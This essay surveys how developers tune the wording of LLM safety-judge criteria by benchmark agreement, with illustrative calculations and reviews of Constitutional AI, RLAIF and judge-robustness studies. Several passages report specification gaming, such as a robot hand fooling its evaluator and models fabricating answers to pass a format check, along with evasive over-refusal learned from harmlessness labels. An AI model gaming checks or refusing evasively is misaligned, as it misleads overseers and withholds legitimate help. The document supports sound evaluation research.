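# Tuning the wording of a safety criterion to maximize benchmark agreement

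## What is tuned, and what would count as drift

Developers often use one AI system to check another. A language model, called a judge, reads a written criterion, such as "which response is safer?", then reads one or more responses from the system under test and returns a verdict. The criterion, also called a rubric, a principle or a policy, can run from one line to several pages. Two phrasings of the same idea can produce different verdicts, so developers have begun to choose the phrasing by search. They try many versions on cases that people have already labeled and keep the version whose verdicts match the labels most often. The question is whether a safety criterion chosen this way still means what its authors intended, and whether anyone would notice if it did not.

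In one common setup, the judge compares two responses. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*, define this judge as a function that takes an input (such as a user's question), two candidate responses and a rubric, and picks the better response. The judge model's parameters stay fixed, so an editor can change only the rubric. Other judges assess a single text. MLflow's *Safety Judge*, a documentation page for an open-source toolkit, describes one that checks content for harmful, unethical or inappropriate material and returns pass or fail with a written rationale. A user can swap the model behind that judge by changing one argument, without changing the criterion.

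Some verdicts become evaluation scores. In the system card for GPT-5, the safety report that came with the model, OpenAI had language models grade completions against its policies and reported a metric named not_unsafe, which it kept as the primary metric in the GPT-5.6 card. Verdicts can also drive content filters. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) announced models that read a developer's written policy at the moment of use and classify messages by it. Verdicts also become training labels when a judge repeatedly picks the better of two responses and another model trains on the picks. An odd reading of "safer" then affects the new model's behavior as well as scores, because the model learns to act in the way that reading favors.

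### The search

Tuning the criterion is now an ordinary product feature. *Align LLM judges with human feedback*, a documentation page from the large data and AI platform Databricks, explains how to fit the platform's built-in judges, including its Safety judge, to human labels. The developer runs the judge on recorded outputs of an application, domain experts review and correct the verdicts, and a single function call returns a new judge. The process requires at least ten labeled records, and Databricks recommends 50 to 100. The experts' labels must have exactly the same name as the judge, because the software uses the name to identify which labels are about safety.

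Databricks puts the benefit at 30 to 50 percent better agreement with human assessments. *Judge Alignment*, the matching page for the open-source toolkit MLflow, gives the same range for a reduction in false positives and negatives instead. A judge that starts at 80 percent agreement can reach 86 percent by cutting its errors by 30 percent, but a 30 percent improvement in agreement would put it at an impossible 104 percent. Neither page gives a source for the figure.

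A program called a prompt optimizer rewrites the text. An earlier version of Databricks' *Align judges with humans* described a default optimizer that refined the judge's instructions over repeated rounds, and MLflow's *GEPA Alignment Optimizer* describes another that does the same. The present default, described in MLflow's *MemAlign Optimizer (Experimental)*, distills the experts' comments into guidelines, appends them to the instructions and retrieves similar past cases, so it is not strictly a search.

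What a search maximizes is easy to write down. Let D be a set of n cases, where case i has content x and a label y, and let J(x | w) be the verdict of the judge when it reads wording w. Then

$$\mathrm{Agr}(w; D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[J(x_i \mid w) = y_i\right]$$

is the share of cases in D on which verdict and label match (the bold 1 counts one for a match and zero otherwise). With the benchmark, the labeled set on hand, in the place of D, this is benchmark agreement. The search starts from a seed wording and keeps the w with the highest Agr among those it has tried. The validation code that Databricks supplies computes this same number for the old judge and the new one and subtracts.

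*AutoRefine* (Shahidi, Poon and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop built at Meta for judges of computer code. Most wording searches work in roughly the same way. The judge runs on a set of training cases with the current prompt, and the program collects the cases where the verdict differs from the label. A second language model reads the judge's reasoning on each of these cases alongside the label and proposes edits. Another call writes the edits into the prompt under a length limit, and the judge runs again. After at most five rounds, the program selects the prompt that did best on separate validation cases. In machine learning terms, the loop adjusts the prompt instead of parameters, with agreement as the objective. Shahidi and colleagues also require every new reason to fail a piece of code to come with a reason to pass one. Without a rule like this, a loop that learns from errors can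 move toward rejecting everything.

Raw agreement can be misleading when one label dominates. Of the 85 test cases in the Meta study, 72 were labeled "pass", so a judge that passed everything would agree with 85 percent of the labels without detecting any failures. Shahidi and colleagues instead use Scott's π, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance and gives that judge a score of −0.08. The loop raised π from 0.36 to 0.60 on the test cases, which were held out from tuning.

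### Three things called drift

"Drift" can mean a change in the criterion's text, its verdicts, or its meaning. The meaning has changed if the criterion now counts different cases as safe, and they are no longer the ones the people who wrote it would pick if they thought about each case. Only a change in meaning is worrying in itself, but changes in text and verdicts are far easier to observe. Test designers would call this a question of construct validity, which is whether an instrument measures the property it is said to measure.

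How much a change in the text affects the verdicts depends on which model is judging, and the effect can be very small. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026) had LLM judges rate how faithfully a sentence reported some data, part of which was deliberately false. They then added to the prompt whether the data were true, false or fictional. This moved Kimi K3's average rating by 0.05 on a five-point scale, which is within the variation between repeated runs. It moved DeepSeek V4 Pro's ratings by about 0.15 and lowered their agreement with human raters.

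Verdicts can also change when the criterion's wording stays the same. On 108 cases that Kochelka and colleagues held out from tuning, the same prompt gave a weighted kappa (another chance-corrected measure of agreement, with partial credit for near misses) of 0.71 with Kimi and 0.35 with DeepSeek. The criterion's meaning need not have changed, since a weaker judge may make more mistakes in every direction.

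Verdicts can also change while the agreement figure stays the same. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an editor model rewrite the rubric clauses on which a panel of five judges disagreed most, without showing it any human labels. The judges' consensus with one another rose, though on two of the three datasets the change did not meet the threshold set in advance. Some ratings must have changed for consensus to rise, but agreement with expert ratings showed no detectable change (a difference of −0.007 in rank correlation, with a 95 percent interval from −0.037 to 0.021).

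The meaning of a safety criterion can change even when its text and every recorded verdict stay the same. Suppose a company replaces its judge model with a newer one that returns the same verdicts on the whole benchmark but applies a different meaning of "safer". The wording and the score would be unchanged, and the two models would differ only on cases that nobody has run yet. They would have to give different verdicts on at least one of those cases for it to make sense to say that the meaning had changed.

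Changing the text can bring it closer to what the authors want, since the seed wording is only their first attempt to say it and may be a bad one. Databricks' research post *MemAlign* gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to delete all files in the home directory. The untuned judge passes the request as safe because the language is appropriate, while the expert marks it unsafe because of malicious intent. One of the post's guidelines reads "Evaluate safety based on intent, not just language", and a judge with that line in its instructions is probably closer to what most people mean by safety than the judge it replaced. That depends heavily on whether the expert's label was right, since people do sometimes clear out their own home directories. *Adapting LLM Judges to Observed Human Annotation Policy through Soft Prompt Tuning* (2026) reports a cruder failure. Llama 3.1 8B, a small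 model, disagreed with human raters on toxicity more than chance would predict, in part because it applied the scale in reverse. When a seed wording fails like that, an edit that reverses the verdicts restores the intended meaning. Drift is therefore better measured by comparing the new text with the intended meaning than with the old text, though the authors may never have written that meaning down in full.

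### Two readings of one criterion

The following example and its numbers are invented. A company wants a judge to pick the safer of two responses. By "safer", the company means the response that gives less help to someone who intends harm (reading A). The search also finds a wording that leads the judge to interpret "safer" as the response that engages less with the request (reading B).

The two readings usually favor the same response. If a user wants to get into an ex-partner's phone, and one response lists the steps while the other refuses, both readings favor the refusal. They differ when one response talks to the user at some length, explains why it will not help and gives nothing usable, while the other is a single line with the name of a spyware app. Reading A then favors the long response, and reading B favors the short one.

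| | Benchmark, 100 pairs | Target data, 100 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| A and B give the same verdict | 90 pairs, 72 of them right | 50 pairs, 40 of them right |
| A and B give different verdicts | 10 pairs: A right on 4, B on 6 | 50 pairs: A right on 40, B on 10 |
| Score of A | 76 | 80 |
| Score of B | 78 | 50 |

On the benchmark, a verdict is right if it matches the label. The target data are the cases to which the company later applies the criterion. These cases have no labels, so a verdict on them is right if it matches what the authors would say on reflection. The search uses only the first column, so it keeps B because 78 is more than 76, even though B does no better than chance on the target data.

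A little algebra shows where the damage comes from. Let d be the share of pairs on which the two readings differ, and q the share of those on which B is right. Since exactly one of them is right whenever they differ,

$$\mathrm{Agr}(B; D) - \mathrm{Agr}(A; D) = d\,(2q - 1).$$

On the benchmark this is 0.1 × 0.2, so B leads by two points. On the target data it is 0.5 × (−0.6), so B trails by thirty. The 90 pairs on which the readings agree don't affect the choice between them, however carefully someone labeled them. The choice of what "safer" means therefore rests on the other ten pairs, which split six to four in B's favor. If each of the ten labels were a coin flip, B would win by that margin or more in 38 percent of such benchmarks. Even if each label had a 60 percent chance of matching A, B would still win about one time in six.

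Reading B is plausible, since one of the rubrics that Ding and colleagues produced led a judge to treat non-engagement as safest. The company in the example is making what they call the "benign validation assumption", that a criterion which does well on the benchmark will do well elsewhere.

The Meta study reports a small real case of the same pattern, though it concerns code quality rather than safety. Shahidi and colleagues retuned a judge for a coding agent whose workflow had changed. On 17 recent test cases, π rose from 0.16 to 0.51. On 16 cases from the older workflow, it fell from 0.50 to −0.02. The samples are tiny (the fall amounts to 12 correct verdicts becoming 8), and the old prompt had an advantage on the older workflow because it was tuned on it. Still, "good code" presumably meant much the same thing before and after the workflow changed. If the pattern is real, at least one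 of the two prompts had been fitted to something besides code quality.

### Overfitting, Goodhart's law and specification gaming

Overfitting is a gain on the tuning cases that does not carry over to new ones. Kochelka and colleagues seem to have overfitted their judge prompt, which they revised repeatedly with DeepSeek as the judge, on 540 cases they had labeled by hand. DeepSeek's kappa was 0.555 on those cases and 0.350 on the 108 held out, a drop they read as a sign of overfitting. Kimi's kappa with the same prompt was 0.71 on both sets, so the revisions had apparently fitted the prompt to DeepSeek's quirks on the 540 cases.

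Reading B may involve no overfitting. Perhaps the benchmark's labelers disliked long conversations about dangerous subjects, even when those conversations revealed nothing dangerous. B would then also score about 78 on a hundred held-out pairs from the same source, which would seem to confirm the wrong choice. More labels of the same kind would reduce the role of chance in the six-to-four split but would not correct for the labelers' preference.

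This matters for how one reads the theory, which is fairly reassuring about overfitting. If someone fixes M wordings in advance and scores them all on n labeled cases, a standard bound says that with 95 percent probability every score lies within

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2M/0.05)}{2n}}$$

of its true value on cases of the same kind. For 50 wordings and 10,000 labels that is about two percentage points. For 50 wordings and 100 labels it is almost twenty. A real optimizer writes its candidates after seeing the errors, so M has to cover everything it might have written. Akinwande and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, deal with this by giving more weight in advance to prompts that a language model finds likely, and they obtain tight guarantees for searched prompts on image-classification tasks. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025)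 points out that the method is harder to apply when data are scarce, which is the usual situation of a team with 50 labels. In any case the guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones. Nothing in it bears on the second column of the table.

Goodhart's law is the more general warning that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on the theory of agents, describes four mechanisms behind it, taken from earlier work by Manheim and Garrabrant, and two apply here. In the regressional kind, the measure tracks the goal imperfectly, so whatever scores highest has probably also been lucky, as B was if the six-to-four split was chance. In the extremal kind, optimization leads to a region where the measure no longer tracks the goal. The target data resemble such a region, but the criterion got there by being applied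 to cases unlike the ones used to select it, not through optimization. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, find that the amount of harm to expect depends on the gap between measure and goal, and they construct an example of over-optimization in which very large gaps are rare, but not rare enough to ignore.

Readers of AI safety work are most likely to think of specification gaming, or reward hacking. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) defines it as behavior that meets the letter of an objective but misses its intended outcome. In its example, a robot was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one but was rewarded for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the red block over. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action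 as specification gaming if developers or users did not intend it and it scores highly. Every frontier model tested did this at least sometimes in a majority of the paper's eight settings. In one setting, one task file in a batch was empty, and models made up an answer because the checker looked only at the format.

In these cases a system finds a way around a fixed objective, whereas a wording search revises the objective itself. The search produces a new criterion that other systems will then have to satisfy, although one can also describe the search as gaming its own fixed objective, Agr, and reading B does pass the two-part test. A closer comparison is the reward model, an objective learned from human judgments. Krakovna and colleagues also discuss an example of this, in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and an object so that the human evaluator thought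 the hand had grasped it. In the block example, anyone who compares the robot's behavior with the instruction "stack the red block on the blue one" can see what went wrong. A model trained under reading B would pass the corresponding check, because its behavior would satisfy the tuned criterion.

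## Constitutional AI: safety principles written by hand and then compared

In 2022, Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, was already training one model on another's verdicts, using criteria its researchers wrote by hand. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) wanted to train a harmless assistant without collecting any human labels for harm. The usual method took tens of thousands of labels, too many for anyone to read and work out what they jointly reward. Bai and colleagues instead used a short list of principles, which they called a constitution. Because the list contains so little information, they wrote, "it's worth studying these bits carefully."

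### The feedback stage

In a preliminary stage, the assistant criticizes and rewrites its own answers, and the researchers train it on the rewritten versions. The feedback stage then produces the labels. The assistant receives a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer and generates two responses. A program draws one of 16 principles at random and builds a multiple-choice question from the conversation, the principle and the two responses, which carry the letters A and B. The judge is usually a language model with no training beyond predicting text. The program reads off the probability that the judge assigns to each letter and rescales the two so that they add up to one:

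$$t_k = \frac{P(\mathrm{A} \mid x, w_k)}{P(\mathrm{A} \mid x, w_k) + P(\mathrm{B} \mid x, w_k)}$$

Here x is the conversation with its two responses, and w_k is the principle that the program drew. If the judge gives A a probability of 0.6 and B a probability of 0.2, the label is 0.75 in favor of A. These fractional labels worked much better than labels rounded to 0 or 1. Bai and colleagues suspect this is because the judge's confidence was fairly accurate, meaning that verdicts given with 75 percent confidence were right about 75 percent of the time. When the judge reasoned in writing first, it nearly always put almost all the probability on one response, so the researchers limited its labels to between 40 and 60 percent. Without that limit, the trained assistant gave more extreme responses.

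A preference model learns from 182,831 of these comparisons, mixed with 135,296 human judgments of helpfulness, to score any response. Reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce responses that score well. The preference model's input doesn't include the principle used to label each pair, and that principle varies, so at best the model can predict roughly the average label over all 16. For the finished assistant, "harmless" therefore means something like the average of 16 wordings, and rewriting one of them can move that average by at most a sixteenth, or about six percentage points. When the criterion is a single tuned text, no averaging limits the effect of rewriting it.

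### Sixteen wordings of "less harmful"

The principles use different criteria for choosing a response. One is to choose the less harmful response and then the one that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". Another is also to choose the less harmful response, but it adds "try to avoid choosing responses that are too preachy, obnoxious, or overly-reactive." A few do not mention harm, such as the one to choose the most "thoughtful, respectful and cordial" answer.

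Bai and colleagues say they chose the principles "in a fairly ad hoc and iterative way for research purposes", and that a larger group of stakeholders should redo the job. They had a labeled benchmark of 438 response pairs, 221 from earlier work and 217 harder ones that mostly tested subtle harms. In some of the new pairs, the right choice was a helpful, harmless message over an evasive one. The researchers wrote the conversations and ranked the responses themselves, so these labels are unusually close to the intended meaning, though they presumably share the researchers' blind spots. They used the benchmark to compare models and prompting methods, and the paper does not describe using it to pick the principles.

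After too much training, the assistant became harsh toward users who asked harmful questions, or ended its answers with stock phrases such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". The researchers therefore rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory responses, and the behavior seemed to improve. They did this small wording search by hand and judged it by their own impressions, so it produced no figure that anyone else could check. But they were observing how the wording affected the trained assistant, which a benchmark of fixed response pairs cannot show.

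Anthropic's change to its guidance for human judges is more instructive. In earlier work, it had asked crowdworkers to choose the more harmless response. This probably produced a lot of data that favored evasion, and models trained on it often gave canned answers like "I can't answer that". For the 2022 comparisons, the researchers told workers that if two responses were equally harmless, they should prefer the one that included an explanation. The harmlessness gap between a model trained only to be helpful and one trained on human harm labels became much smaller. Bai and colleagues attribute this to the new instruction, although they had also switched to a different supplier of workers. The old labels seem to be a real example of reading B, in which "safer" means engaging less with the request.

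### One general principle against a list

Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, compared principles aimed at particular faults with a single idea, roughly "do what's best for humanity". The specific principles covered five traits that a chatbot's answers can express, including a desire for power and a desire for self-preservation, with four principles for each trait. The general idea had nine wordings, including the question of which response is "less existentially risky for the human race". The researchers chose these wordings "somewhat arbitrarily" and did not try to optimize them.

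One of their comparisons isolates the effect of the wording. They had the judge label the same pairs of responses to about 99,000 questions, once under the specific principles and once under the general ones, and trained a preference model on each set of labels. Any difference between the two models has to come from the principles. They tested both models on nine sets of questions, most with 1,000 items, where one answer expresses an undesirable trait and the other does not.

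The specific principles did a little better on average. The general ones nearly matched them on some traits, but on an AI's insistence on its own identity, they led to the right choice only about 60 percent of the time, where chance is 50. Kundu and colleagues suggest that the link between that trait and the good of humanity is weaker. The general principles did better on ordinary harmfulness, measured on 500 pairs of responses where four crowdworkers had all agreed on the less harmful one. Among the models trained on specific principles, the larger ones were better at spotting the five traits but worse at spotting ordinary harm.

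A wording search run on the trait questions would therefore have kept the specific list, even though it was the worse criterion for judging ordinary harm. The comparison is slightly unfair because the specific principles weren't written for ordinary harm, but someone who relies on the benign validation assumption could easily use them for that purpose.

A preference model trained on labels from the general principle, using a broader set of 97,706 questions, recognized ordinary harm better than one trained on human labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, even though the questions did not target ordinary harm. This worked only at the largest size tested, 175 billion parameters, and the general principles seemed to have little effect at 52 billion. Judges have improved a lot since 2023, so the size limit probably matters little now.

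On a plain reading, two of the specific list's four principles about identity also contradict each other. One favors the response with "greater belief in the continuity of identity", while another favors the response that avoids implying a "persistent identity across time". Because the program drew one principle at random for each pair of responses, the conflict would show up only as labels closer to fifty-fifty. Averaging over principles protects against one bad wording but also makes it harder to find.

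Kundu and colleagues then trained assistants with these preference models, and the results depended on how they measured harm. Crowdworkers who compared responses found an assistant trained on the general principle plus human helpfulness labels nearly as harmless as one trained on the 2022 principles. An assistant trained on the general principle alone became evasive after about 250 training steps, and it did poorly in these comparisons because the crowdworkers had instructions to penalize evasion. The same assistant was the most harmless of the three on an automatic harmfulness score from 0 to 4, which did not penalize evasion. The researchers write that the two measures "capture distinct notions of harmfulness". Someone who selected a criterion by the automatic score would have chosen the one that led to the evasive assistant.

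They also call it a "potentially huge problem" that the general principle leaves the judge to decide what "good for humanity" means. Its interpretation will reflect the culture and period of its training data. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) adds that the resulting bias is hard to detect before deployment.

### Google's comparison of judge prompts

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google chose the wording of a judge's prompt by its agreement with human labels, which neither Anthropic paper did. They tested several prompts on three tasks: summarizing posts, giving helpful answers and giving harmless ones. The judge was PaLM 2 L, a large Google model of the time. A "base" prompt essentially asked which response was better, and a "detailed" prompt resembled the instructions that human raters receive. The researchers also varied the number of worked examples and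 whether the judge reasoned in writing before it answered. They asked every question twice, swapping the order of the two responses, because the judge tended to favor a response for its position.

They scored each prompt by benchmark agreement on 3,000 to 4,000 pairs per task, and then used the best prompt for each task to label the training data. For harmlessness, the percentages were:

| Prompt | No examples | One example | Two examples |
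|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 69.4 | 71.7 | 72.1 |
| Detailed | 70.1 | 71.5 | 71.6 |
| Base, with written reasoning | 70.6 | not reported | not reported |
| Detailed, with written reasoning | 70.1 | 69.9 | 69.2 |

The detailed wording beat the base wording by 0.7 points when the prompt had neither examples nor reasoning, but trailed it by 0.2 to 0.5 points in the other like-for-like comparisons. Adding examples helped more than changing the instructions. The best prompt, which combined the base wording with two examples, scored 2.7 points above the plain base prompt (the paper's text gives the gain as 1.7, which does not match its table).

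The differences between the two wordings are also small enough to be chance. If the wordings gave different verdicts on 400 of 4,000 pairs, a half-point lead would mean that one was right on 210 of those pairs and the other on 190. Coin flips would give a particular wording at least that large a lead about 17 percent of the time. There may also have been little left to gain, since a reward model (another name for a preference model) trained on the human labels themselves matched only 72.1 percent of held-out labels.

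The source of the labels is a larger worry. Lee and colleagues took them from the dataset Anthropic published with its earlier work, for which crowdworkers simply chose the more harmless response. If that data favors evasion, as Bai and colleagues believe, some of the winning prompt's agreement may come from a preference for evasive answers, and the amount can't be determined from the percentage. Researchers have also used this dataset to select principles. *C3AI* (2025) describes a statistical procedure that used 300 of the dataset's harmlessness conversations to cut 58 Anthropic principles to 15. Other researchers infer principles directly from labels.

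Lee and colleagues tested whether higher agreement leads to a better trained model, but only on summarization and with two models. One was trained on labels from the plain base prompt, which agreed with humans 76.1 percent of the time, and the other on labels from a detailed prompt with written reasoning, which agreed 78.0 percent of the time. Human raters significantly preferred the second model's summaries. This supports choosing prompts by agreement, though the researchers say that two models are too few for a firm conclusion. At the intermediate step, however, the reward model trained on the higher-agreement labels matched 74.2 percent of held-out human preferences, while the one trained on the lower-agreement labels matched 77.9 percent.

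No one ran the equivalent test for harmlessness, but the available figures suggest that agreement with human labels is a poor guide. The reward model trained on the judge's labels matched human preferences less often than one trained on human labels (69.7 percent against 72.1). Yet raters called the responses of the assistant that learned from the judge harmless 88 percent of the time, against 76 percent for the assistant that learned from humans. One explanation is that the judge's labels were better than the human ones. Another is that the assistant trained on the judge's labels refused more often. Raters assessed each response on its own, so a flat refusal would presumably pass as harmless.

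### Reasons and judgment in the 2026 texts

By 2026 the leading companies had moved well away from short lists of principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) is more than 35,000 tokens (word fragments) long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026), whereas the 2022 principles were one to three sentences each. *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution* (Azar, 2026) reports that the new text favors reasoning from principles over rigid rules but keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. Anthropic uses the text to rank responses during training, so it is still a criterion in the sense of the 2022 paper.

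OpenAI has moved in a similar direction with its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave. An earlier version, presented in OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, was meant to cover every reason for refusing a request and included default rules on formatting and tone. The October 2026 version drops most of the style rules and organizes the rest around five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need good judgment in situations "their instructions don't explicitly address". Minimizing harm now means respecting firm boundaries and considering an action's foreseeable consequences, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Detailed moderation policies are still a separate kind of text.

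A criterion's meaning might be harder to shift by rewording if the criterion states its reasons. In the earlier pair about an ex-partner's phone, a judge that reads only "choose the safer response" could prefer either the long refusal or the response that names a spyware app. If the criterion adds "because a person who intends harm may use what the response provides", the judge should prefer the refusal. If an editor then changed "safer" to "less engaged" and left the reason alone, the reason would no longer fit the instruction, and a reviewer would have a good chance of noticing. The results of Kundu and colleagues offer some support, since their general principle works much like a reason and carried over to ordinary harm, which its training data did not target.

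The protection is weaker if the search may edit the reason too, because it can delete a reason that doesn't affect the benchmark verdicts without lowering agreement. A reason also needs interpreting. "Good for humanity" gave little guidance about an AI's identity, and it did not prevent the assistant trained on it alone from becoming evasive. That assistant's failure came from too much training under a fixed criterion, though, so it is only indirect evidence about rewording. A direct test would reword the same criterion with and without its reason and count how many verdicts change. Neither Anthropic's 2023 experiments nor Google's included such a test.

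Reasons probably help human reviewers more reliably than they restrain a search over wordings, but reviewers still need hard cases to check those reasons against. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, complains that many of the new examples have "overdetermined answers" and so do not teach a reader what to do in difficult cases. Like the 90 benchmark pairs on which readings A and B agreed, such examples cannot show which reading a reworded criterion expresses.

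## Whether safety judges follow the wording they are given

A criterion, with or without its reasons, affects verdicts only as far as the judge applies it. Judge models arrive with a notion of safety from their own training. Their verdicts may depend on that notion, or on incidental features of a response, more than on the text in the prompt. One way to measure the influence of the text is to hold the cases fixed, replace wording w with wording w′ and count the verdicts that change:

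$$\mathrm{Flip}(w, w') = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[J(x_i \mid w) \neq J(x_i \mid w')\right]$$

Only a changed verdict can alter agreement with the labels, so the benchmark agreement of two wordings can differ by at most Flip(w, w′). The difference is often smaller because verdicts that change from wrong to right offset those that change from right to wrong.

### An apology in front of the same answer

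Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, asked 11 judge models from 2023 and 2024 which of two responses was safer, with a tie allowed. The judges got little guidance beyond that question and two worked examples. They compared 2,303 pairs of responses to requests involving misinformation, self-harm, toxicity, sexual content and child sexual abuse. The researchers then changed things that should not affect safety. They added an opening apology, an invented source or a closing offer of more help, made the phrasing wordier, or swapped the order of the two responses. In one example, a user asks for ten tweets claiming that chemtrails are real, and the altered response opens with "I'm sorry, as a chatbot I cannot respond to this" but then supplies the tweets.

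In one test, the judge compared a response with an altered copy of itself, so the right answer was always a tie. The score is the percentage of comparisons that the altered copy won minus the percentage it lost. The other test was closer to ordinary use. The judge compared responses from two different models, the researchers altered all the responses from one of them, and they measured how far that model's win rate moved. Results for six of the judges, in percentage points, were:

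| Judge | Agreement with human labels | Apology, response against its own copy | Apology, two models compared | Order, two models compared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 71 | +66 | +6 | +18 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 69 | +76 | +12 | −23 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 67 | +97 | +15 | −4 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 66 | +67 | +10 | −29 |
| Command R | 62 | −49 | −8 | 0 |
| Command R Plus | 62 | −2 | +1 | +13 |

(In the last column, a positive number means that the judge favored whichever response came first.)

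The 97 is less serious than it looks, because a very slight preference is enough to decide between two nearly identical texts. The 15 is more worrying, because a developer could easily mistake a gap of that size between two models for a real difference in safety. The invented source usually counted against a response, by up to 8 points. Wordiness hardly mattered when the judge compared two models.

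Command R Plus tied for the lowest agreement with human labels and was the least affected by these alterations overall, while Llama 3 70B had the highest agreement and strongly favored responses with apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant explain that if 80 percent of the safe responses in a labeled set contain an apology, a judge that detects apologies will agree with most of the labels, so agreement alone can't show whether a judge is detecting apologies or safety. Maximizing agreement on such a set does not rule out wordings that make the judge rely more on apologies.

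The researchers also tried juries, which decide by majority vote. The best one combined Command R Plus with Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, which have opposite order preferences. It matched 70 percent of the human labels and was much less sensitive than a typical single judge, but apologies and order still affected its verdicts. They chose its members using results from the same tests, so it may do less well on new material.

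The human annotators worked from a detailed rubric, while the judges had almost no criterion. The experiment therefore shows what a judge relies on when the wording leaves "safer" undefined. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant suggest asking narrower questions, such as whether a response contains misinformation, but they did not test whether a fuller criterion would reduce the effect of the apology.

### Policies that contradict a judge's training

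Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, did give judges a full definition and then changed it. They call a judge steerable if modifying the safety policy is likely to change its verdict on a case, and they measure this with the flip rate above. Their 13 judges included GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and three models built for safety checks. They ran each judge five times per case and used the majority verdict.

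A judge can reach high agreement under a normal policy without following it, because the policy probably resembles what the judge learned in training. The researchers therefore removed the definition, and accuracy stayed within two percentage points of its previous level, if anything rising slightly. They then wrote policies that depart from the usual notion of safety. One made every mention of self-harm safe and every mention of sexual content unsafe. Another made any mention of a sensitive topic unsafe, including requests for self-harm support resources. Human annotators had already recorded the topic and severity of each case, so the researchers could work out the right answer under either policy without new labeling.

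On 779 requests in French, Arabic, Korean and Japanese, the new policies should have changed more than 15 percent of the verdicts, but the judges changed about 5 percent on average.

The judges are unlikely to have misunderstood the new policies or been poor at following instructions. Most of them applied a deliberately absurd policy, under which only ball sports are unsafe, with more than 95 percent accuracy to texts about sports and school subjects. Some judges did worse on real safety cases. None of those cases mentioned ball sports, so the right verdict under this policy was always "safe", but the Claude models got 15 to 35 percent wrong.

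In the most informative comparison, the researchers kept the content of the policies but removed the word "safety" and had the judges sort requests into category A or category B. Accuracy barely changed under the original definition. With the two altered definitions, the judges changed their verdicts more than twice as often as before, though still less often than they should have. The new prompt also described both categories topic by topic, so its clearer layout may explain some of the improvement. Still, the judges could evidently apply more of the text than they did when asked about safety.

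The familiar word "safer" seems to lead judges to apply a boundary that the rest of the criterion does not easily change, which is a problem for anyone tuning that word. Alloula and colleagues conclude that developers who think they are applying their own policy may end up applying a frontier lab's. Some judges were consistently easier to steer than others (GPT-5.2 was among the easiest, Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the hardest), but steerability did not correlate significantly with accuracy, so choosing a judge by its benchmark agreement does not select for steerability.

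Worked examples in the prompt had little effect either. The average F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) on the multilingual requests was 0.71 with correctly labeled examples, 0.69 with swapped labels, and 0.68 with no examples. A few weaker judges did worse with swapped labels on another dataset. The examples were chosen at random, so the result may not apply to tools like MemAlign, which retrieve past cases similar to the one being judged.

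Added text helped when it supplied information the judge lacked. A short explanation raised the average F1 score by 0.06 on requests that used slang or referred to events after July 2025. Judges also respond to changes in a policy's overall strictness. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) reports that switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32 to 71 percent of verdicts, on a sample that deliberately included many borderline cases. Judges therefore do use the criterion, but they seem to have trouble following it when it requires a verdict that contradicts what they learned about a particular kind of content.

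### The same policy in other words

Language models used to be known for their sensitivity to phrasing. Weng and colleagues cite earlier work in which formatting changes alone moved accuracy by up to 76 percentage points, and later work warning that crude scoring methods had exaggerated such effects. Their own study is more careful in two ways. Three annotators had to agree that each rewritten policy kept the original's meaning in six respects, including its scope, exceptions and risk tolerance. The researchers also ran the original prompt three times and subtracted the rate at which verdicts changed between those identical runs.

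The judges read records of what AI agents had done and decided whether each was safe. The rewrites restructured sentences, replaced words with equivalents (such as "is prohibited from" for "must not") or moved the exceptions into a section at the front. The percentages of changed verdicts were:

| Judge | Identical prompt, run again | Added by equivalent rewrites, overall | Added by moving exceptions to the front |
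|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 5.0 | 3.5 | 9.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1 | 7.6 | 6.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

GPT-5.6-sol, the only frontier-scale model of the five, changed its verdicts no more often after a rewrite than after a rerun. The other four are small, cheap models of the kind developers often use as judges, and for three of them the overall effect of rewording was statistically significant. The effect also depended on the policy. GPT-5.4-mini was the least sensitive of the small judges under this policy but the most sensitive under a second one.

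In one case where the verdict changed, an agent had correctly refused a clearly illegal request, but the judge rated its conduct unsafe under the original policy and in every rerun. Moving the exceptions to the front changed the verdict to "safe", although no exception applied. Weng and colleagues rightly count this as a measurement failure, but the new verdict is also better. A search that compares verdicts with labels would therefore count the change as an improvement due to the new wording.

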